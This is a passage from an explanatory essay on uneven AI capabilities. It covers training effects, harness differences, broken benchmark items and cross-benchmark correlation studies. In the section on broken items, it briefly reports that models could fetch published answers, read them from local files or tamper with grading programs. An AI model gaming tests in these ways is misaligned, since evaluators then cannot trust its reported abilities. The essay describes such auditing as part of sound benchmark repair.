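Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. On a board that was already solved, it only had to produce the full stop, but it again kept making moves and lost. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

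The choice of training boards caused this. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. The model had seen the right last move a million times, because every training solution ends with one, but almost certainly only after a long series of other moves. It had learned to continue the program's solutions without learning a rule that also worked when starting from a nearly solved board.

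The failure looks strange to us because people learn the puzzle by starting with the easy boards, which are unusual in the training data. If so, adding some to the data should repair that fault and only that fault. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* makes the same argument about full-sized models, after trying a sliding puzzle on Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek's R1 and others that are now old. Its author is certain that such models would learn these simple tasks if trained on them, but worries that all their other training wasn't enough.

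Bhatia's model is a clean demonstration because we know everything it was trained on. But it had no other text to learn from, so we can't tell from it how often a broadly trained model would fail this way. Large models do sometimes treat a new problem as a familiar one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar video games, examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, when it was about combinations of keys.

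### How checkable answers widen a gap

Reinforcement learning adds a second source of uneven practice. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the likely change behind o1 as a move from only minimising prediction errors to maximising reward. A widely used version of the method, group relative policy optimization, works as follows. The model produces several answers to the same problem, and an automatic checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then compares each reward with the group's average:

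advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the two right answers.

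If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the problem, even if one attempt was wrong only in its last line. Eight right answers also give no signal, but by then the model has little left to learn from that problem.

Small differences in early ability can therefore grow. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, about 90% of its groups of eight attempts will contain at least one right answer. At a success rate of 1%, about 8% of groups will, and at 0.1%, less than 1% will. The same amount of computing produces over a hundred times as many useful groups at a 25% success rate as at 0.1%, and each improvement makes the next useful group more likely.

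Bhatia's model would start poorly on its easy boards under this scheme. It gave its first wrong move a probability above 97%, so fewer than 22% of groups of eight would include a different first move.

Training can recover from a slow start. When only one of eight answers is right, that answer has an advantage of +2.65, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. Developers can also sample more answers, begin with easier problems or supply worked solutions. But someone has to notice the weakness and do that work for the specific task family, which fits the view that abilities improve through separate training.

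### Tasks without an answer key

Many tasks have no checker. A program can run tests on code or compare a number with the known answer, but it can't do the same for a business plan. Andrej Karpathy considers this the main reason for the uneven progress. As The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports, he argues that this kind of training depends on whether we can verify a result, not whether we can specify how to reach it. He says that the more verifiable a task is, "the more amenable it is to automation".

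Karpathy illustrates his explanation with two OpenAI products as they were in April 2026. The free voice mode stumbled over silly questions, while the paid coding tool Codex could spend an hour reorganising a large codebase. This contrast is poor evidence for his explanation, because the voice mode ran on an older model and Codex had a much more capable harness. A fair test would give the same model, in the same harness, tasks that differ only in whether a machine can check them.

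The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, reached a similar view from interviews, a literature review and a workshop. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* describes models as matching human experts in some fields where work is easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, and lagging elsewhere. According to AISI, rewards are hard to construct in those other fields because the results of a strategic decision may take years to appear and may be impossible to trace to it, and because some work calls for taste or intuition, which people struggle to rate objectively. AISI mostly interviewed experts who expect larger language models to lead to human-level AI, so its account does not represent the whole field.

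Even within a single job, automatic tests may measure only some of the skills needed. A test can establish that a program gives the right output, but not that other programmers will find it easy to maintain. If training rewards only correct output, a model could become excellent at producing it but remain mediocre at writing maintainable code.

### Progress where no machine can check

Critics of this argument can point out that models have also become better at writing, giving advice and other tasks that no machine can mark right or wrong. If models could improve only through checkable rewards, they should not have improved at these tasks. AISI itself accepts that models are not limited to verifiable fields.

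On the separate-training view, abilities can be trained without an automatic checker to supply the reward. Pretraining text includes essays and advice as well as proofs, and larger models learn more of it. Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, which provides a reward for writing, though it is noisier and more expensive than testing code. In the summer of 2025 there were rumours that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would extend training with automatic checking to every field, but according to The Decoder, nothing concrete had appeared by April 2026.

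If any improvement can be attributed to some form of training for it, the view that abilities are trained one by one risks explaining everything after the fact. To avoid this, it has to predict that fields nobody trains for will lag, and that gains in mathematics will do little for, say, essays. AISI suggests watching for officially judged wins in contests that no machine can grade, such as essay prizes. A win would show progress, but it would count against separate training only if the developer hadn't also trained the model to write essays. Training a model on one family of tasks and testing it on another is a more direct test.

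Researchers without access to a model's training can still test the general-capability view's prediction about new and unusual benchmarks. Burnham recommends this in his Epoch AI article, as long as the questions haven't leaked into training data, but he sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they don't know what is unusual for it. Benchmarks also attract attention partly because the best models do badly on them.

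What an ARC-AGI-3 score shows about general ability depends on how the model was trained. When The Decoder described errors in which models mistook one game for another, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness. That rise would be strong evidence for a deep general ability if OpenAI had done nothing to prepare the model for games of this sort. If OpenAI had trained it on thousands of similar games, the rise would be what we would expect if abilities are trained one by one.

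Burnham doesn't expect progress to stop in the contingent world. He sees no limit in principle to how many tasks developers can add to training, and they have had the money to keep adding them. But each gain on each benchmark would need its own data and computing, so broad improvement would last only as long as investors and customers kept paying for it.

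## The case that many gaps come from the comparison or the test

The general-capability and separate-training views both assume that most benchmark scores are accurate. The measurement view is based on doubts about that accuracy. If those doubts are justified, part of the unevenness comes from the measurements rather than the models.

### The human yardstick

People would look uneven if we compared them with a pocket calculator, since they can follow a joke but most can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads.

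*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses a distinction from linguistics and child psychology to make such comparisons fairer. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them puppet shows, babies stare longer at objects that float in mid-air, which suggests they expect unsupported objects to fall.

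Firestone proposes allowing for the limits of both people and programs when comparing them, and he uses examples from image recognition. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a program call a cat a dog. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human retina first, the changes needed to fool the program looked doglike to people too. Programs also labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to pick from the same list agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

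In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models. One example is a test on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, where the verb must agree with a distant subject. People did better than models in the original experiment, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When a second researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

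The human baseline can also be wrong. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Buckner, 2019) argues that critics often measure machines against an inflated idea of human competence. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar video games, is a recent example. People can solve all of its games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but that doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. The score rewards finishing in few actions, and the standard for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who didn't. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but showing that people can solve the games is still different from showing that most people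 do well on them.

Allowing for these limits doesn't always close a gap. Firestone describes an experiment in which all nine image-recognition networks tested did little better than guessing when judging whether two simple shapes were the same or different. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Blurred vision couldn't explain the failure, the people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and even ducklings can manage similar tasks. Firestone concludes that those networks, which were an older kind than today's language models, really lacked something.

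The yardstick argument also can't explain differences among the models themselves, such as the strengths that Burnham found Claude models to have in common.

### The software around the model

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model and the games were the same, but the harness was different. These are the results at four settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

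| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best for each harness and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the two harnesses' scores differed by 36 points.

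OpenAI had traced the problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

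ARC Prize still reports the standard score because a minimal harness treats every company's models alike. It adds that this harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that a truly general system should be able to manage with its own notes. Astra's 62.7% understates its ability to work out the rules, but it reflects a real weakness if deciding what to write down is part of learning a new game.

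The harness doesn't explain the whole difference between models either. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores came from different harnesses. When both models use the standard harness, Astra still leads by 55 points.

For a wider range of tasks, the best evidence comes from Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 54 benchmarks. They tested each model in both Terminus-2, a harness that works with any company's models, and its developer's own harness, such as OpenAI's Codex. This gave a score matrix with 16 rows, one for each pairing of model and harness.

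The first principal component of this matrix looks like general capability and accounts for 67.1% of the variance. The second accounts for 10.1% and puts all eight Terminus-2 rows on one side and all eight rows from developers' harnesses on the other. When Shi and colleagues analysed the Terminus-2 rows alone, the first component rose to 73.7% and the second fell to 8.2%. Some of what looks like a second ability in published scores may therefore be an effect of the harness. The harness could also explain part of the resemblance among Claude models, if their scores tend to come from similar harnesses. But a smaller second component remained with the harness held constant, and eight models are too few to identify it.

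Overall, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, Shi and colleagues found that the best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, while harnesses differed by only 0.087. But the models ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and the difference would be smaller among the leading models. On a later set of 82 hard tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% with Codex and 19.5% with Terminus-2, which has no built-in image or web tools. That difference is larger than GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 when each used its developer's harness.

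### Broken items

Some tasks are hard only because they contain mistakes. Shi and colleagues started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in no more than a third of their attempts. An AI auditor narrowed these down, and people with experience in the relevant fields reviewed what was left. Across more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. Because these were tasks that models usually fail, we can't assume that a third of all benchmark tasks are faulty.

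One broken task came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming jobs. The task's tests checked for particular labels and log messages that were not in the instructions, so a correct program would fail. In four tasks from another benchmark, GAIA2, the test waited for simulated events that never happened, and every attempt ran out of time.

An easier check is to run a benchmark's own reference solutions through its tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, 4 of the 500 reference solutions (0.8%) failed. On SWE-bench Pro, 15 of 730 were invalid and another 9 took too long, about 3% in total. On GSO, which asks models to make programs faster, the scoring rated 13 of 102 reference solutions as slower than the original program on some runs. This check misses many benchmark faults, because a reference solution can pass a test that requires something missing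 from the instructions, such as a specific log message.

Even a small share of broken items matters once models become good. If b is the share of items that no correct answer can pass, and p is the model's success rate on the rest, then

score = (1 − b) × p

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items are broken. A model that solves half of the sound items scores 47.5%, and broken items account for about a tenth of its failures. A model that solves 95% of the sound items scores about 90%, and broken items account for just over half of its failures. Anyone who studied the better model's failures to find its weaknesses would mostly be looking at errors in the benchmark.

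Correcting a benchmark's faults can also lower scores. Shi and colleagues found benchmarks where a model with internet access could download the published answer, and others where it could read the answer in its own files or tamper with the grading program. They cite earlier audits of SWE-bench that traced many apparent successes to leaked answers, memorisation and weak tests. Stricter tests changed the models' ranking.

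Even after Shi and colleagues had repaired or removed the broken tasks, GPT-5.5 reached 28.0% on the 82 hard tasks that remained, and no other pairing of model and harness did better. Shi and colleagues had selected these tasks for difficulty, so the score does not show how well models do ordinary work, but it is good evidence that they have real weaknesses.

### Puzzles that were too long or impossible

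The best-known dispute about such errors began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which a team at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The team wanted problems that it could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

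A simulator checked every move. On medium-sized puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 did better than their counterparts without reasoning, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and began to fail at around eight, which take 255. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy reached zero, the models produced less reasoning, despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a way that generalises.

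Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that many of these failures came from the test. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution, yet the Apple team had marked models as wrong for not finding one. Long Hanoi solutions also wouldn't fit in the space available. At about 10 tokens per move,

tokens ≈ 10 × (2ⁿ − 1)

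so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is more than the limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he admits that he ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

The objection about River Crossing is decisive for the puzzle sizes that are impossible to solve. The objection about output length explains much less, because a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggests that models cut their answers short to avoid excessive length. The programs are also inconclusive, because they show that a model knows the procedure, while the original test also required it to carry out hundreds of steps without error.

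A small error rate on each move can look like a collapse in ability as puzzles get longer. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and one error ruins the solution, it will solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, 73% of the time (0.99³¹). It will solve the eight-disk version, which takes 255 moves, only 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵), even though its ability at each step is the same. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12, so the larger puzzle seems to have made the individual moves harder.

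Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) later tested the objections directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks and asked for only the next few moves, then repeated this until it finished or made a mistake. Each answer was short, but Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

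The River Crossing results were different. Given only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved the one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The comparison with Apple's results isn't exact, because Gemini may have been better at the puzzle than Claude and R1. Claude had also failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on few examples of River Crossing from the web, an explanation we would expect from the separate-training view.

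### Telling a bad test from a missing ability

These cases suggest that evaluators can check the measurement view by correcting the suspected fault in the format, tools or items, changing nothing else, and testing again. If the gap vanishes, the test caused it. The gap on nested sentences passes this check, but the failure at eight disks does not.

A gap is a difference between two scores, so the tester has to apply any correction to both. Suppose a model scores 80% on coding and 50% on games, and a new harness raises the games score to 70%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 10 if the coding score stays at 80%, but only to 25 if the same harness raises it to 95%.

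The correction also mustn't supply the ability that the test was meant to measure, and researchers can disagree about what that ability is. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles in which a model is shown how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a shuffled one. Critics took this as evidence that the models had no general skill at analogy. Defenders answered that a shuffled alphabet requires counting along the letters, which models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether the failure comes from the parts of the model that produce its successes or from other parts, but a tester who sees only the answers can't tell.

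Users have reason to care less about the distinction because they use the whole system. If a product discards a model's reasoning after each step, its customers get the weaker performance, even if the model could do better in another setup. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex because those match real use. By the same logic, testers should keep a poor setting if the product uses it.

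This argument doesn't apply to gaps that come from broken or impossible test items, such as taking six pairs across a river in a boat that is too small, because nobody needs to do those tasks. It does apply to gaps caused by the harness, but the cause affects how long those gaps will last for users. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score by changing two settings, without further training.

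## How far a score on one task family predicts another

Nobody tests a model on everything users might ask of it, so buyers and regulators use its scores on some task families to predict how it will do on others. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the tasks and, less obviously, on which models were used to calculate the correlations between task families.

### Why the range of models matters

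Suppose that each model's score combines a general level and a specific deviation, as in Spearman's model. If both parts have the same spread on two benchmarks, the correlation between the benchmarks is

r = general variance / (general variance + specific variance)

where each variance is the square of the spread (strictly, of the standard deviation).

In a sample that runs from small old models to the newest large ones, general levels might have a spread of 25 points. If the task-specific deviations have a spread of 5 points, the correlation between scores on two task families is r = 625 / (625 + 25) = 0.96. Among a few close rivals, general levels might have a spread of only 3 points, and the same deviations give r = 9 / (9 + 25) = 0.26. The correlation falls only because the models' general levels are closer together. A customer choosing between the leading models needs the correlation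 among close rivals, but most published correlations come from wide samples.

Epoch AI calculated correlations between 15 benchmarks, every pair of which had at least five models in common. It used rank correlation, which compares models' rankings instead of their scores, because scores on benchmarks near saturation stop rising linearly with scores on the others. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Going by these medians, a coding benchmark predicts how models rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as another mathematics benchmark does.

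According to Epoch AI, the wide range of model release dates helps explain why time horizons and FrontierMath correlate highly with other benchmarks even though current models differ on them. METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

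Some of the correlations are also based on very few models. If two benchmarks were unrelated, a sample of five models would still show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The medians vary less by chance than any single correlation, and the small difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is more informative than either number alone, provided that both kinds of pair cover similar periods.

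### Removing model size

When the models in a sample differ widely, one can remove the effect of a factor that makes them differ and measure the correlation that remains. Kearns (2025) did this for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and 19 kinds of multiple-choice puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

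The average rank correlation between puzzles was 0.64. Correlations ranged from 0.11, for a sports quiz and a logic puzzle about liars, to 0.93, for two puzzles that involve looking up the attributes of listed objects. Kearns then fitted a curve to each puzzle that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. Size therefore accounted for some of the agreement between puzzles, but most of it remained after adjusting for size.

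Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. When he ran a factor analysis on the raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the puzzles had in common. In his preferred model, which includes size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But that model also differs from the original in another way. It converts each score s to

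log((s − c) / (1 − s))

where c is the score from pure guessing. The conversion puts scores on a scale that stretches near the guessing rate and near 100%. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly as before. The single dominant factor broke up because of the conversion, so its disappearance isn't evidence that it was only size.

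The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence, although parameter count is a rough measure of scale. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text, and the correlations in Kearns's curves still reflect those differences.

### Removing release date

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure something that other benchmarks don't. Zhu used release date in place of model size, which developers seldom publish for their leading models. Zhu took the scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, as it stood on 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness, which removes one cause of the second component that Shi and colleagues found when they compared harnesses.

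Zhu's main sample had 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort, so the same model can appear more than once. Zhu counted four of the benchmarks as economic:

- GDPval, in which judges compare models' answers to professional tasks
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, which involves work on a computer's command line
- τ³-Banking, a set of multi-step banking jobs
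- τ²-Bench, in which a model serves customers with the help of software tools

The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific problems and code, long documents and following instructions.

All the benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. A curve based only on release date explained about half the variation in models' scores on that factor. When Zhu subtracted a linear time trend from each benchmark's scores and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

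That drop of 14.9 points narrowly missed the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial date effect. It is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop. With only one configuration per model, which left 89 models, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%. Subtracting the date trend also removes real progress, since later models have better data and training methods. The adjusted share therefore measures how far models agree across benchmarks given their release dates, and isn't a corrected estimate of how general their abilities are.

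After the adjustment, Zhu's rule for how many factors to retain supported only one, so there was no separate economic factor. In the three-factor version, which the rule didn't support, the four economic benchmarks all had their highest loadings on the same factor. But a test of hard command-line coding and a test of broad knowledge loaded on it more heavily than two of the economic benchmarks did, so "economic" doesn't describe it well.

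### One factor, but better predictions from three

Zhu also tested prediction directly by hiding one economic benchmark, summarising the other eleven, and using the summary to predict scores on the hidden benchmark for models that were not used to fit the predictor. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the hidden benchmark.

| Information used | Root-mean-square error | Variation explained |
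|---|---|---|
| Release timing and size | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 0.433 | 81% |

If a benchmark's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, using three factors instead of the average would reduce the error from about 7.1 points to 6.5. The gain was small but consistent: squared error fell by 0.037 squared standard deviations (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), and by almost the same amount when each model appeared only once. Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly found that a second pattern improved predictions in their larger and sparser matrix.

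The factor analysis and the prediction test seem to conflict on whether one number is enough, but the rule for keeping a second pattern in the factor analysis was very hard to satisfy. In the raw data, each of the 12 benchmarks contributes one unit of variance. The general pattern accounts for 9.53 units and the next largest for 0.91. Zhu's rule, called parallel analysis, keeps a second pattern only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of second patterns in random tables of the same size, which was 1.57 units. The general pattern leaves only 2.47 units for all the others, so a second pattern would have had to account for 64% of the remainder. A real but modest second ability could fall short of that threshold and still make predictions more accurate.

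The better predictions also don't show that paid work requires a separate ability. Three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks slightly more, by 0.048 on average. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the eleven used to predict it. Hiding all four at once would be a stronger test, but Zhu acknowledges not running it.

The advantage of several factors also depended on the prediction method. It appeared with two linear methods, which add up the factors with a weight for each. The three factors did worse than the average with two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by whether their scores pass certain cut-offs. They did worse by 0.23 and 0.18 in squared units, a much larger difference than the linear gain. The tree methods were already less accurate, and Zhu points out that they got worse with three inputs on only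 96 models. That is a plausible explanation, since more inputs give a tree more ways to find groups that exist only by chance. But Zhu hadn't specified a method in advance, so the case for several factors depends on having a good reason to prefer the linear methods.

### Is the general factor getting weaker?

We might expect scores on different benchmarks to correlate less as developers specialise. Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this has already happened. He divided models released from 2019 to 2025 into four periods. For each period, he measured how much of the variation in scores a single component explained across four older benchmarks, two of mathematics, one of general knowledge and one of coding.

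| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, agreement between scores on different task families peaked when every company was taking the same approach of building larger models and training them on more data. It fell when companies began to use different designs, specialised training in code, and reasoning models such as o1.

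The data from the last period can't support that interpretation. Krakauer checked his other results by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component explained 64% or more of the variance in one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a share more often. Krakauer says that he couldn't apply the test to the last period and that the apparent second factor in that period is only descriptive.

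The fall from 92% to 80% is based on very few models, eight for the first figure and seven for the second. Krakauer argues that it can't be an effect of release date, because the models within each period came out only months apart. But it could still reflect a narrower range of ability among the models. On a similar set of five benchmarks, the average score rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third, which left less room for the best models to score well above the rest. By the formula at the start of this section, if the specific deviations had a spread of 5 points throughout, a fall in the spread of general levels from 15 points to about 8 would lower the correlation from 0.90 to 0.73, even if no model had become more specialised.

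Krakauer's results for the whole period are more solid. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation, or 77% after he subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark. All ten correlations stayed positive. Zhu's larger and more recent sample also shows no sign of a collapse. Its first component explained 79% of the variation across twelve benchmarks in July 2026.

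### Tests from neuropsychology

Most of these benchmarks are ones that developers follow closely. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tried something less usual by giving ten models three tests that psychologists use on people:

- In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the person or model works out which pattern completes a three-by-three grid.
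- In the spatial working memory test, they search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that they should know are empty.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, they discover from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes without warning.

Each test had text and image versions. In the last two tests, the researchers supplied a record of earlier moves because models have no memory between turns.

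Models' averages on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, as the general-capability view predicts for an unusual test. The researchers also found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores on ten standard benchmarks across 156 models. But scores on the image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the average on the 11 standard benchmarks. They correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark of visual puzzles, for the six models with scores on both.

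With only ten models, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, and for 0.09 it runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Haznitrama and colleagues also switched off reasoning for two models on the matrices, because those models used up their output limits before answering. This could have weakened the correlation with benchmarks that the same models took with reasoning on. The low correlation is a good reason to test visual puzzles separately, but it doesn't establish that the ability to solve them is independent of other abilities.

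The gap between text and images within a single test is clearer. On the harder image version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1, but it scored 0.989 when the same information also appeared as text. People did about equally well on the image and text versions. Over three identical runs of the easier image version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Its scores varied too much for one run to predict the next accurately, so no other benchmark could have accurately predicted the result of a single run either.

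### From basic abilities to work as an agent

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* whether scores on ordinary benchmarks predict how well models work as agents that use tools over many steps. They compared 15 services from eight model families on the banking tasks of τ²-Bench, where an agent must serve a simulated customer while following the bank's rules on identity checks and confirmations.

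Each service had seven scores for basic abilities, such as knowledge, reasoning and picking out relevant information. The researchers also used an automatic labelling program to grade 1,451 conversations on seven operations, including planning, choosing the next action, recovering from errors and stopping at the right point. The program had no information about which model it was grading or whether the model had completed the task. The researchers predicted each service's task score using only services from other model families, so that results from closely related models couldn't inform the prediction.

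| Information used | Rank correlation with actual score | Average error in points | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other families | – | 8.46 | 0 |
| Basic abilities | 0.416 | 6.91 | 0.382 |
| Operations | 0.693 | 4.83 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.776 | 4.63 | 0.733 |

Q² is 1 minus the squared error of the predictions divided by the squared error of guessing the average. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions as accurate as guessing the average. Predictions from seven benchmark scores had an average error less than a fifth lower than guessing the average.

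The much better results from operations don't show that one task family predicts another, because the operation grades and the task scores come from the same conversations. An agent that chose the wrong actions in a conversation would probably fail that task, so the same mistake would lower both its grade and its score. Grading the operations helps evaluators find where agents go wrong, but they have to run the agents on the tasks first.

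The weak result for basic abilities has several possible causes. Agent work may depend on skills that question-and-answer benchmarks don't measure. The sample also included only recent, capable models, with knowledge scores from 84.2 to 91.6 and reasoning scores from 63.0 to 74.0. We should expect weaker correlations across such narrow ranges than in a sample like Zhu's. And fifteen services are very few for estimating separate weights for seven abilities.

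Some prediction errors were too consistent to be noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third of the 15 on knowledge and fourth on reasoning, but its overall grade for operations was the second-lowest, at 54.8 against a predicted 68.5. The three Claude services all beat their predictions, by 5.5 to 8.0 points. When Guo and colleagues split the tasks into groups and repeated the analysis, the services came out in a similar order. They also restarted three models from identical points in saved conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's rules more often than GLM-5.2 or Claude Fable 5.

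Zhu had independently found that a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than predicted on GDPval. That benchmark involves quite different work, and Zhu's method predicted scores on it better than on any other economic benchmark. Two studies with different tasks and predictors therefore found that the same model had a weakness its high scores elsewhere did not predict.

### Ranking models, estimating scores and ruling out weaknesses

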